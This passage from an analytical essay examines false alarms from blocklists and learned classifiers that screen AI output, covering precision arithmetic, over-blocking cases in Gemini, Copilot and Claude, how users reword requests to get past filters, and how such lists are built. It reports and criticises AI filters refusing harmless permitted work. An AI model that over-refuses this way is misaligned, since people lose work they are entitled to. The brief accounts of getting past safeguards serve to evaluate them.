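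The list also removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model had assigned the dialects from the wording, so some of the labels were probably wrong. These are also shares of all pages, and some of the removed ones may have been obscene. Dodge and colleagues also read samples of the removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation, and found that 36% of those with the word "gay" and 22% of those with "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual.

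## Which of the old errors carry over to AI outputs, and what changes their rate?

Google's word list dropped harmless web pages containing the word "gay", and the diction tool would flag "Nobody at the inquiry disputed the fact", because both programs matched listed strings and ignored the text around them. Companies that screen AI output with a phrase blocklist should therefore expect the same kinds of error as the makers of writing tools had, but not the same rate, because that depends on the entries, the length of the answers and how much of the text is bad.

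### The errors side by side

Several of the AI examples below come from Google's Gemini models and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Both have used lists of forbidden words. The first five rows show false alarms, and the last shows a missed error.

| Error | Writing tools | AI filters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sense of a word | "employ" in "The mill will employ forty people" | "negro", Spanish for black, in a lesson on colours | Both sides |
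| Quotation or discussion | "basic fundamentals" in the title of a report | A sensitive term in the transcript of a legal document | Both sides |
| A field's normal vocabulary | "terminate" in a software manual | "gender" in a fashion company's code | Both sides |
| Match inside a longer word | "wise" in "pairwise" | "secret" in "secretary" | Writing tools; inferred for AI output |
| Outdated entry | "finalize", now a standard word | "Elara", once models stop overusing the name | Inferred on both sides |
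| Missed paraphrase | "make use of", when the list has only "utilize" | A sex advertisement with no listed word | Both sides, but the AI evidence comes from web text |

The evidence is best for the first three rows, but even there, the evidence on AI outputs is mostly complaints from individual users, which show that an error happens but not how often.

The BSD version of the DICTION list includes "employ", presumably because "use" is often enough, but this means it also flags sentences about hiring. It also includes "fabricate" and "liable", which have exact meanings in manufacturing and law. A similar error seems to have stopped Gemini partway through translating a children's lesson. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, a user describes asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to translate a Spanish lesson plan for young children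 into Filipino. The developer interface returned only the code BLOCKLIST. In Google's web interface, the translation stopped in the list of colours, just after "morado" (purple). The next three colours were "rosa", "blanco" and "negro", and a reply blamed "negro", which is Spanish for black but also an outdated English term for Black people that many find offensive.

The reply was a guess, but Google's documentation makes it plausible. According to Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason*, the code BLOCKLIST means the model stopped because the content contains "forbidden terms". An older version of the documentation refers to a "terminology blocklist". DICTION's list only had to deal with English, but a list that screens a multilingual model's outputs can match a word that is offensive in one language and ordinary in another.

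The thread *finishReason `BLOCKLIST`?* describes another user who got the same code when Gemini 1.5 Pro transcribed legal documents on sensitive subjects. A transcript has to repeat the words of the original, just as a letter that mentions a report has to give its real title. Quotation probably causes a larger share of the false alarms on AI text than it did at Bell Laboratories, because writers there mostly ran their own prose through DICTION, whereas people often ask language models to translate, transcribe or summarise other people's writing.

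Discussing a phrase causes false alarms, just as quoting it does. While choosing keywords for their school filter, Fei and colleagues found that "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" scored as risky but also came up in lessons on law, citizenship and health. They removed such terms from the list or gave them less weight. In one of their examples, a pupil asks about the difference between free speech and hate speech. The researchers were looking at pupils' questions, but a good answer to this one would also contain "hate speech".

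Copilot had trouble with words that are ordinary in some fields. NYU's *Banned* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist there, found a coded list of 1,170 words in the program. The list applied to both what programmers typed and what Copilot wrote, and it included "Israel", "communist" and "liberal". In a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, users complained that Copilot also stopped on code containing "gender" or "sex", and blamed a list of banned words. One worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories of data.

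DICTION made the same mistake with "terminate", and the BSD list would make it with "order of magnitude" in a physics paper or "conjecture" in a mathematics paper. But MacDonald's users could stop the program from flagging a word their work required. A company that applies one list to all its model's users has to choose entries that suit programmers, nurses and lawyers at once, which is much harder than choosing them for one laboratory's reports.

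False alarms from matches inside longer words are less certain to carry over to AI outputs. In the best-known case, from 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't open accounts with the internet provider AOL because its profanity filter found an obscene word inside the town's name. PromptGate's matching rule would cause the same error today, but it screens requests rather than outputs. Copilot's list was probably safer because it consisted of hashes, which are codes calculated from words. To search for a hashed word, a program normally calculates the code of each word in the text and compares it with the codes on the list. "Sussex" and "sex" have different codes, so a list containing the hash of "sex" wouldn't match "Sussex".

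The BSD list has outdated entries such as "finalize" and "prioritize", which some style guides once condemned and most readers now accept. Nobody seems to have counted how many false alarms these words caused. Lists of overused AI phrases could go out of date much faster. An entry like "Elara" is useful because current models use the name far too often. If developers train the next models to avoid it, a larger share of the remaining uses will refer to Jupiter's moon, and most of the flags could be wrong.

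A program that ignores meaning also misses paraphrases. The BSD list flags "We utilize a second pump" but not "We make use of a second pump". Stranisci and colleagues found a similar gap in training-data filters. An advertisement in which a woman offers a respectful man "a very exclusive service" passed two word lists and two classifiers, although at least one of the student reviewers wanted it removed. Of the 257,210 sentences that passed all four filters, one guardrail labelled 2,948 as toxic or demeaning. Many of those labels may have been wrong, because the students disagreed with most of the guardrails' flags.

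### The same filter on rarer text

Suppose that one sentence in ten is bad, and that a filter flags 90% of the bad sentences and 5% of the acceptable ones. Of 1,000 sentences, 100 are bad, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 acceptable sentences, so 90 of its 135 flags are right. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

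This imaginary filter flags 13.5% of sentences, and 67% of its flags are right. DICTION's record was similar, with about one flag for every seven sentences and an acceptance rate of 50–75%. But a base rate of 20%, a recall of 50% and the same false alarm rate would fit that record equally well, with 14% of sentences flagged and a precision of 71%, so the similarity doesn't show that DICTION had a recall of 90%.

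Suppose a company uses the first filter to look for dangerous instructions in a chatbot's answers, where only one sentence in 1,000 contains any. The table shows the results for 100,000 sentences. The last row is for a list with a much lower false alarm rate. Recall is 90% in every row.

| Base rate | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
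| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The filter is the same in the first two rows. It flags 90% of bad sentences and 5% of good ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a sentence is bad by 18. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a flag raises them to 2 to 1, but if they start at 1 to 999, it raises them only to about 1 to 55.

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the real figure must vary widely with the list's subject and the users. Overused AI phrases are common in model outputs, so a list of them could be as precise as DICTION. An equally broad list of words about weapons or poisons would do far worse. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, only about 11% of the biology list's flags on web pages were correct.

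Improving the model can also make the filter's flags less reliable. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and bad sentences fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the broad filter's precision drops from 1.8% to about 0.2%. Readers are safer, but about 998 of every 1,000 sentences the filter blocks are acceptable.

### Entries that rarely occur in ordinary text

A blocklist can be useful even when bad sentences are rare. In the last row of the table, only one sentence in 1,000 is bad, but nearly half of the flags are correct because the false alarm rate is 0.1%. A list can have a rate this low if its entries hardly ever occur in acceptable text.

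In an extreme example, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested whether AI models that recommend products would repeat fake brands planted in web pages. The researchers searched the models' answers for the invented brand names, some only two Chinese characters long, and counted a match even inside a longer string. Because this method is crude, they also tried it on 275 answers that the models had written from unpolluted pages, and found no false alarms.

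A false alarm rate of about 1% could still produce no false alarms in 275 answers by chance. But even the most resistant model repeated the fake brands in 13.3% of cases, and the researchers' upper estimate of the false alarm rate, from a larger check, was 0.69%. At those two rates, at least 94% of the matches would be correct.

The researchers had the advantage of inventing the names themselves. Few harmful ideas come with a word that nobody uses for anything else. A useful entry also has to be much more common in bad text than in acceptable text, and being rare doesn't guarantee that. The name "Guido Scorza" hardly ever appears in ChatGPT's answers, so a filter on it has a tiny false alarm rate over all answers. But if most of the answers that name him are accurate, most of the filter's flags are still wrong.

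### Longer answers

DICTION printed the flagged sentence and left the rest of the document alone. A filter that withholds a whole answer because of one match gives every sentence a chance to cause a false alarm. If the filter flags a share *f* of acceptable sentences, and the flags fall independently, then it blocks this share of acceptable answers with *n* sentences:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Sentences in the answer | Answers blocked at 5% per sentence | Answers blocked at 0.1% per sentence |
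|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

A false-alarm rate that a writer could tolerate in DICTION would therefore make a chatbot almost unusable for answers longer than a few sentences. No company could use such a list to block a public chatbot's answers for long, so the lists in use presumably contain much rarer phrases or block only part of an answer.

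Flags cluster by subject, because an answer about the gender pay gap will use the word "gender" in many sentences and an answer about bread may never use it. Suppose a filter raises 100 false alarms in 100 answers of 20 sentences each, which is 5% of sentences. If the flags fall independently, about 64 answers contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten, only 10 answers do. Far fewer answers are affected, but the people who got those 10 may well ask about the same subject again and lose the next answer too.

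Answer length also changes what a base rate means. The precision of 47% applies when one sentence in 1,000 is bad. If instead answers are twenty sentences long and one answer in 1,000 contains a single bad sentence, only one sentence in 20,000 is bad. The careful list, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per sentence, would then block about 20 acceptable answers for each bad one. The broad list would block about 640, even if it caught every bad answer.

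### When the reader can't overrule the filter

Suppose a writer needs ten seconds to read and dismiss a wrong flag from DICTION, and a teacher needs ten minutes to finish a translation that a filter cut off. The second false alarm takes 60 times as long to deal with. For the two tools to waste the same amount of time on the same number of sentences, the filter's false alarm rate has to be 60 times lower, or about 0.08% instead of 5%.

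But a blocking filter may prevent something much worse than a wordy sentence. A company can weigh that benefit against the harm of false alarms by asking how many false alarms it accepts for each correct block. At a precision of 67%, the filter makes two correct blocks for each false alarm, so it is worthwhile if a correct block does slightly more than half as much good as a false alarm does harm. At 1.8%, a correct block has to do more than 55 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Blocking working instructions for a poison could easily do that much good, but blocking an impolite word probably wouldn't.

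The comparison gets worse for the filter if the user can't find out what went wrong. The user who was translating the Spanish lesson received the code BLOCKLIST but not the word that had caused it. The user with the legal documents had already turned off every safety setting and asked how to switch off the blocklist, whether the model could mask the forbidden term instead, and where to read the list. The only suggestion in reply was to instruct Gemini to censor offensive language itself. That might have got the transcript past the filter, but it would also have changed the wording of a legal record.

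DICTION users could suppress an entry, but neither of these users had found a way to suppress the entry that matched, so both would probably get the same false alarm whenever they returned to the subject.

Users also can't tell what kind of filter has stopped them. In *Take the context into consideration before saying the content is prohibited*, a user describes asking Gemini to put legislation into plain English. Gemini refused a section on helping military investigators combat the sexual exploitation of children, with an error saying the content was prohibited. The user suspected "a simple match for certain terms". That would explain the refusal, but a learned classifier could have made the same mistake. Google's documentation has a separate code for prohibited content and doesn't explain how Google detects it.

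### Do learned classifiers escape the problem?

A learned classifier can use the rest of the sentence, so it should be able to tell a bombe from a bomb. It can also flag text that contains no suspicious word.

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took online comments that human annotators had not labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each one was toxic, so every "yes" was a false alarm. A smaller model sorted the comments by whether they contained an offensive term, such as an insult, slur or swear word. The rates below come from their published counts.

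| Collection | False alarm rate with an offensive term | False alarm rate without one | Share of false alarms with no offensive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate (several platforms) | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that roughly half of the false alarms involved no offensive term; the share across all three collections was 42%. It was highest on the news sites because fewer than 5% of the acceptable comments there contained an offensive term, so even a low false-alarm rate among the rest produced most of the errors. The share also depended on the threshold for flagging a comment. GPT-4o rated each comment from 1 to 5, and 24% of the false alarms had no offensive term when the researchers counted only ratings of 4 and 5 as flags, compared with 54% when they also counted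 3.

GPT-4o was still between five and nine times as likely to flag an acceptable comment if it contained an offensive word, an error that blocklists also make. But it also wrongly flagged some comments without offensive words, and a list of insults, slurs and swear words would have flagged few or none of those. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, judged the comment "Yes you are." to be toxic.

Some of these errors came from associations with a topic. Wang and colleagues put different introductions in front of the same 5,000 acceptable comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.0% of them after "In a discussion about something, someone commented" and 2.1% after an introduction that attributed the comment to a Republican in a discussion about politics. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose much less, from 0.6% to 0.8%. A blocklist would flag the same comments under both introductions, unless one of the introductions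 contained a listed word.

Errors like these are also harder to trace. DICTION put brackets around the phrase it had matched, but when Wang and colleagues asked models to explain their false alarms, the models gave vague answers that could have applied to almost any rude remark.

Stranisci and colleagues found that learned guardrails often agreed with a plain list of sexual vocabulary. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the three guardrails scored about 0.5 against the list, and the third scored 0.25. Some agreement is appropriate, because sexual text usually contains sexual words. More worryingly, among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the guardrails and the list both flagged those that mentioned transgender people more often than those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 76.8% and 48.5% for the list, and 68.3%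 and 43.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

Classifiers, too, can produce mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. GPT-4o flagged 7.5% of the acceptable comments from news sites. At that rate, on a site where one comment in 1,000 is toxic, at most 1.3% of the model's flags would be right, even if it caught every toxic comment. Counting only ratings of 4 and 5 as flags would raise that limit to 5.6%, but the model would probably miss more toxic comments.

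GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. Among the eleven models that Wang and colleagues compared, larger ones tended to raise fewer false alarms. But filters on recent models can still fail badly on harmless text. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 computer-generated logic puzzles, most of which hide their clues in invented documents such as an invoice, a water-stained receipt or a note on the back of a photograph. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the provider's content filter blocked 585 of the 600 attempts. The model got nearly all the facts right on the 14 puzzles it answered.

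The puzzles are about shipping records, hotels and theatres, so the blocks were almost certainly false alarms. Their cause is unclear. Eisner concludes that the puzzle text triggered the filter, which would mean the filter checks requests, but doesn't explain how it works. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 600 puzzles, so the company can't have applied one word list to every model. Either a list used only for certain models or a learned classifier would fit the results.

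Claude Opus 5's refusals also depended on how the puzzle was presented. It refused all 120 puzzles stated in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. Because the two versions use different words too, this result doesn't show whether a list was responsible.

The 97.5% block rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because one program generated all the puzzles from the same few templates. Anything in a template that set off the filter once would probably set it off nearly every time, so the 585 blocks may come from only a handful of separate mistakes.

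## Do people adapt to AI filters as writers adapted to checkers?

When the diction tool and its successors raised false alarms, writers ignored the flags, customised the tool, accepted its advice or reworded their sentences. Each of these reactions takes a different form when an AI filter blocks an answer, because the user usually can't overrule the filter and often has no setting to change.

| What writers did | What an AI user can do | Evidence that people do it |
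|---|---|---|
| Ignored the flag or switched the tool off | Use the product less, or leave it | A few users' own accounts |
| Customised the tool | Apply for a looser filter, or change a setting if they are a developer | Companies' documents |
| Accepted the suggestion | Take a weaker answer, or give up on the question | Almost none |
| Reworded until the flag went away | Reword or translate the request | Users' accounts, and studies of social media |

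Most of the cases from 2026 involve learned classifiers, or filters whose workings the company hasn't explained. People blocked by a phrase blocklist would probably react much as the people in these cases did, since users can rarely tell which kind of filter blocked them.

### When the filter switches to an older model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It warned at launch that the conservatively tuned classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first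 Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company wanted to release the model quickly and improve the filters afterwards.

The 5% figure counts all flags, right and wrong, so it is only a rough upper limit on the false alarm rate. It is also an average, and the rate varied widely between users. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry caused a fallback, so a biology student might have triggered one in every session and a novelist none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar problem for independent organisations, which couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

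A false alarm does less harm when the user gets an answer from an older model than when the answer is blocked. Suppose an answer from the new model is worth 10 points to a user, an answer from the older one is worth 8, and a blocked answer is worth nothing. The user then loses 2 points per false alarm with a fallback and 10 with a block, so a company could raise five times as many false alarms for the same total loss. A fallback doesn't help people who need the new model, though. A tester who wants to measure Fable 5 has no use for answers from Opus 4.8, and could publish a misleading score if some of them went unnoticed.

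Fallbacks still annoyed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Even after Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, one person joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". These complaints don't show how often harmless questions failed, because nobody counted the ones that got through.

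### Leaving, or using the product less

In March 2026, users of AI Studio, Google's website where developers can try its Gemini models, began to complain that a filter was erasing whole answers after the model had written them. In their forum thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one user reported moving to Claude for creative writing because it did the work without blocking it.

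Others had mixed motives. One person in the same thread had also switched to Claude but listed the filter last of four reasons. The first three were that AI Studio turned long pasted text into attachments, that its input box was hard to use, and that Google had withdrawn an older model. Another user had cut their time on the site from three or four hours a day to about one. They were tired of waiting and asking again, and often stopped when the free allowance ran out instead of paying for more. People rarely give up a tool for a single reason, and Gingrich had the same difficulty explaining why Bell System staff used the Workbench less each week.

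A forum thread also attracts the people with the worst experiences, since users whose answers arrived had little reason to post. This thread had more than 200 messages by the spring, but some were daily reminders to a Google employee. One contributor estimated that at least 70% of the blocks they had met were false positives. That would mean a precision of 30% or less, but it is one person's impression of their own blocks.

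Some AI Studio users found that the Gemini app, Google's product for the general public, accepted requests that AI Studio blocked. By September, users were complaining about the app too. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that collects criticism of AI, describes users who couldn't get help with stories that mentioned blood. In another case, the app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a possible security risk. The users blamed an app update from around 26 August.

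The evidence that Google tightened the app's filter is thin. The blog relies on users' posts, which are better evidence that people were angry than of what Google had changed. The update's release notes, as the blog quotes them, list only improvements to the models. A new, more cautious version of the model could have produced much the same refusals without any change to the filter.

### Customising a filter that belongs to someone else

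A software writer tired of flags on "terminate" could add the word to a personal dictionary. The closest equivalent for an AI user is to ask the company for a looser filter. Anthropic offers selected cybersecurity organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in that field access to its models with safeguards that permit more biology.

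Like the personal dictionary, these programmes solve the problem that a flag can be wrong for one profession but right for everyone else. But the company decides who qualifies, and the looser filter covers a whole field, while MacDonald's users could suppress a single word without asking anyone. A schoolteacher preparing a lesson on viruses probably wouldn't qualify and would have to wait for the company to improve the filter for everyone.

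Developers who build products on a model often have settings for its safety filters, but the company behind the model can take them away. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes Jack Darcy, an Australian developer working on a platform for victims of sexual violence. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the filter settings apparently stopped working. Apps like Darcy's have to discuss subjects that a general filter is likely to block, and the update reportedly made some of these apps unusable. The people who relied on them had never had settings of their own. DICTION's users, by contrast, kept their own pattern files, so a change to the default list didn't remove their choices.

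### Rewording the request

Several AI Studio users tried to find wording that the filter would accept. One reported that it blocked a harmless question as "prohibited content" until they replaced the digit "2" with the word "second". An Iranian user found that, over several attempts, the filter blocked a request in Persian but accepted the same request in English. A third user complained that it blocked Russian sentences about laundry on a line and about a hair tie. The Russian words for these can also mean "underwear" and "condom".

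The users could easily have been wrong about the causes. The same thread contains many reports that a blocked request went through unchanged on the second or third try. If a filter randomly blocks a harmless request half the time, even an irrelevant change will appear to work half the time, so the user who replaced "2" may have learned a rule that doesn't exist. The Persian example is more convincing because the user tried both versions several times. That user suspected that Google had different policies for different nationalities, but a classifier trained on too little Persian would produce the same result.

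Retrying also uses up the user's daily limit, since several people reported that blocked requests counted towards it. With a limit of 20 requests a day, a user would get about 10 answers if the filter blocked half of all attempts at harmless requests, and about four if it blocked 80%.

An output filter is even harder to avoid by rewording, because the model chooses the words being checked. A parent could ask how many iron tablets are dangerous for a toddler without typing "lethal dose", but the reply may well contain it. Some filters also check other text that the user didn't write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5, which cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the request. Any of these can trigger a fallback, and the user can't reword a web page that the model has found.

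It is unclear whether any of the AI Studio blocks came from a phrase list. The laundry example looks like simple word matching, but the filter also blocked a Russian sentence about the quality of a compressed picture, and no word in that sentence is obviously suspicious. One user thought the filter sometimes behaved like a second language model and sometimes like a simple keyword detector. Both behaviors could occur if Google runs a list alongside a classifier, or if it runs a classifier that relies too much on single words.

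### Coded spellings on social media

People who post on social media have a stronger reason to reword, because they want an audience and a platform can hide or delete their posts. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators. The creators used altered or invented words, such as "le$bean" for "lesbian", because they expected TikTok's software to penalise videos that used the ordinary word. They also tried to choose spellings that their intended viewers could recognise and find.

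This is the closest parallel to writers who kept changing a good sentence until the flag disappeared. The creators thought the platform flagged harmless videos by mistake, and they changed the spelling before any flag appeared. But they were guessing at what the software would do. Interviews can show why people use coded spellings, but not whether TikTok would have removed a video with the normal spelling, and 19 volunteers are not enough to tell how common the practice is.

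A larger study, *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), examined 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 by communities that promoted eating disorders. After Instagram restricted some of their tags, members adopted altered spellings, which became more complex over time. Posts under those spellings drew more participation, and their other tags suggested more material about self-harm. The filter therefore missed more of the posts it was meant to catch, while the original tags stayed on the list.

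Together, the two studies suggest that rewording reduces a list's recall but not necessarily its false alarms. Determined users learn the new spellings, while someone who uses the ordinary word innocently, perhaps in a warning about eating disorders, still triggers the old entry. Suppose a list correctly flags 80 posts and wrongly flags 20. If the spelling changes in 60 of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, the list makes 20 correct flags and 15 false alarms, and its precision falls from 80% to 57%.

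AI users have less need for coded spellings because most of them talk to a chatbot in private and have no audience to reach. They can also ask another chatbot the same question.

### Why did "delve" become rarer?

In early 2024, researchers and journalists pointed out that ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in abstracts from a large online archive of papers and found that "delve" and several other known signs of AI writing became markedly rarer soon afterwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, continued to become more common.

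Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors changed how they used language models, for example by choosing among the model's drafts or editing them. If so, those authors were behaving like writers who remove a phrase to satisfy a checker. No filter was blocking their papers, but they may have worried that readers would see "delve" and stop taking the work seriously. That worry would have discouraged them from using the word, as a blocklist would.

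The counts also fit other explanations. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and newer models may use "delve" less. If a model puts the word into 10 of every 100 abstracts it drafts, the count falls to 5 if half the authors delete it, or if nobody does but the next model uses it half as often. Some authors may have told the model to avoid the word. Others may never have used AI and dropped a word they had always liked, in which case the suspicion of AI writing caused them to change good text.

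A general decline in AI use is a less likely explanation, because it should have made "significant" rarer too. If authors were avoiding suspicion, they had more reason to drop "delve". It was rare in abstracts before ChatGPT, so a reader might notice it, whereas "significant" has a standard meaning in statistics and appears in too many papers to suggest AI use. But developers who read the same articles about "delve" could have trained their next models to use it less for the same reason. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare authors' drafts with their published abstracts, or give successive models the same papers to summarise.

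A blocklist entry for "delve" would have become a less reliable sign of AI writing. If AI accounted for 90 of every 100 uses in early 2024, and those 90 fell to 10 while the 10 human uses stayed, the entry's precision would have dropped from 90% to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the kind of change that Geng and Trotta describe would lower precision. Models trained against a list can shift to other wording, so fewer flags don't necessarily mean that the text has improved.

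### Companies adjust their filters too

The BSD list's editors added exceptions for "not until" and "unwise", apparently after seeing false alarms, and OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days of the publicity. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers twice in the two months after launch, first to catch more and then to catch less.

The first change came after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for this.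 Anthropic considered the original miss a borderline case because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Some of the false alarms were deliberate from the start. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With the margin, the classifiers are still likely to catch a slightly disguised dangerous request, and someone who gets past the edge of the filter will mostly reach harmless material. Criterion's developers made the opposite choice for article errors, accepting many misses to keep its flags reliable. Both choices are reasonable, since a missing "the" does far less damage than help with a biological weapon could.

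The second change, in August, was to the biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, listing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts for comments. The company then used the rules to make new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

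That 85% roughly indicates how imprecise the first version was. Suppose the first version produced 100 biology fallbacks and the new version produces 15 on the same questions. If the new version is right to let the other 85 through, at most 15% of the original flags were correct by the new standard. But at launch Anthropic meant to block almost all biology, and by that standard most of the 100 were correct.

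Complaints may have hastened the August change, but Anthropic didn't credit them in the announcement, and it had promised at launch to reduce false alarms. It also had its own records, because for Fable 5 it began keeping all business customers' data for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Bell Laboratories had nothing comparable for DICTION. The new policy had a drawback, however, because some of the outside testers withheld their confidential prompts when they learned of it.

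Google has been less open about AI Studio. By July, one user in the forum thread thought the filter had become milder and wondered whether that spring's criticism had persuaded Google to relax it. Others still found it unpredictable.

Complaints about misses carry more weight than complaints about false alarms. A single report of a bypass led the US government to step in and a model to go offline for almost three weeks, while thousands of wrongly flagged biology questions might lead only to jokes and cancelled subscriptions. This gives a company good reason to tighten a filter immediately and loosen it slowly.

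### The people who simply accept the block

Of the ways writers responded to checkers, trusting them too much is the hardest to find among AI users. Galletta's team could measure it among Word users because they knew which flags were wrong. An AI user who trusts a filter too much might conclude that a harmless question was improper, accept a worse answer from a less capable model, or avoid the subject in future. These reactions are plausible, but the 2026 complaints can't confirm them because people who accept a block don't complain.

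Company logs wouldn't settle it either. If a patient asks about a medicine and gets blocked, the log shows one blocked question and then nothing, whether the patient goes to a pharmacist, gives up, or never really wanted to know. Logs also don't include the questions people decide not to ask.

A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen users a looser filter for a month, then counting how often each group returned to the same harmless subjects and asking a sample of users what they did after a block. If the group with the stricter filter asked fewer of the medical questions that filter would have allowed, that would be good evidence of self-censorship. Until someone runs such a test, we can only guess whether AI users defer to wrong flags as readily as Galletta's students did.

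## How can a blocklist be built to flag less acceptable text?

Users can do little about false alarms from an output filter, so the people who build the list need to prevent them. Much of the relevant experience comes from spam filters, online forums and video sites, where people have maintained such lists for years.

### Choosing the entries

A good entry is much more common in bad text than in acceptable text. The simplest way to find such entries is to take comments that moderators have already sorted and calculate, for each word, what share of the comments containing it they rejected. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes a list of this kind, which gives each comment the score of its worst word. The share is the word's precision, so it depends on how many of the sorted comments were bad. If a word scores 60% on a sample where half the comments are bad, only about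 1.5% of the comments it flags would be bad on a site where one comment in 100 is bad.

Fei and colleagues used a measure that depends much less on the mix. To build their school filter, they had a language model extract candidate keywords from public sets of dangerous requests, then look for harmless and figurative uses of each one. "Kill" shows why this matters, since a pupil may ask how to kill a "zombie" process on a computer or how killer T cells find an infection. People then reviewed the results. Each of the roughly 20,000 keywords got this score:

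score = [(*a* + α) / (*b* + α)] / [(*c* + α) / (*d* + α)]

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of unsafe examples with and without the keyword, *c* and *d* are the same counts for safe examples, and α is a small constant, usually 1. The score is a smoothed odds ratio, the odds that an unsafe example contains the keyword divided by the odds that a safe one does. The table gives the score for two invented keywords in 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe questions.

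| Keyword | Unsafe questions with it | Safe questions with it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "forge a prescription" | 40 | 0 | (41/961) / (1/1,001) | 42.7 |
| "poison" | 90 | 60 | (91/911) / (61/941) | 1.5 |

"Poison" catches more than twice as many unsafe questions, but it's a much worse entry because it's nearly as common in safe ones. Adding 1 to each count avoids dividing by zero for "forge a prescription". It also keeps very rare keywords from the top of the ranking, since a keyword that appears in one unsafe question and no safe ones scores only 2.0.

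Even with a score of 42.7, only about 4% of the flags on "forge a prescription" would be right if one question in 1,000 is unsafe. The real share may be much higher, because 1,000 safe questions are too few to measure how rare the phrase is in safe text. If it turned up once in 100,000 safe questions, its score would be about 2,100, and about two-thirds of its flags would be right. A developer who wants to block rare harms therefore needs far more safe examples than unsafe ones.

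Fei and colleagues ranked their keywords by score and compared four cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 20%. The top 5%, about 1,000 keywords, gave the best F1. Experts then removed noisy entries and added missing ones, partly in response to problems in real use, which left 350 keywords. A developer who minds false alarms more than misses could choose the cut-off by F0.5 instead of F1, which would probably give a shorter list.

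The researchers removed phrases like "hate speech" or gave them less weight. These phrases may have scored high because the safe examples included too few questions from lessons on law and citizenship.

A match with any of the 350 severe keywords blocks a question immediately. Other keywords count only after a learned classifier has checked the context. The classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1, and the question takes its highest sentence score. The system blocks questions that score above 0.92 and passes on those that score 0.04 or below. For scores in between, the model answers with extra instructions for the subject, so a false alarm usually makes the answer more cautious rather than blocking it. One pupil who asked for urban horror stories received a warning about anxiety and disturbed sleep.

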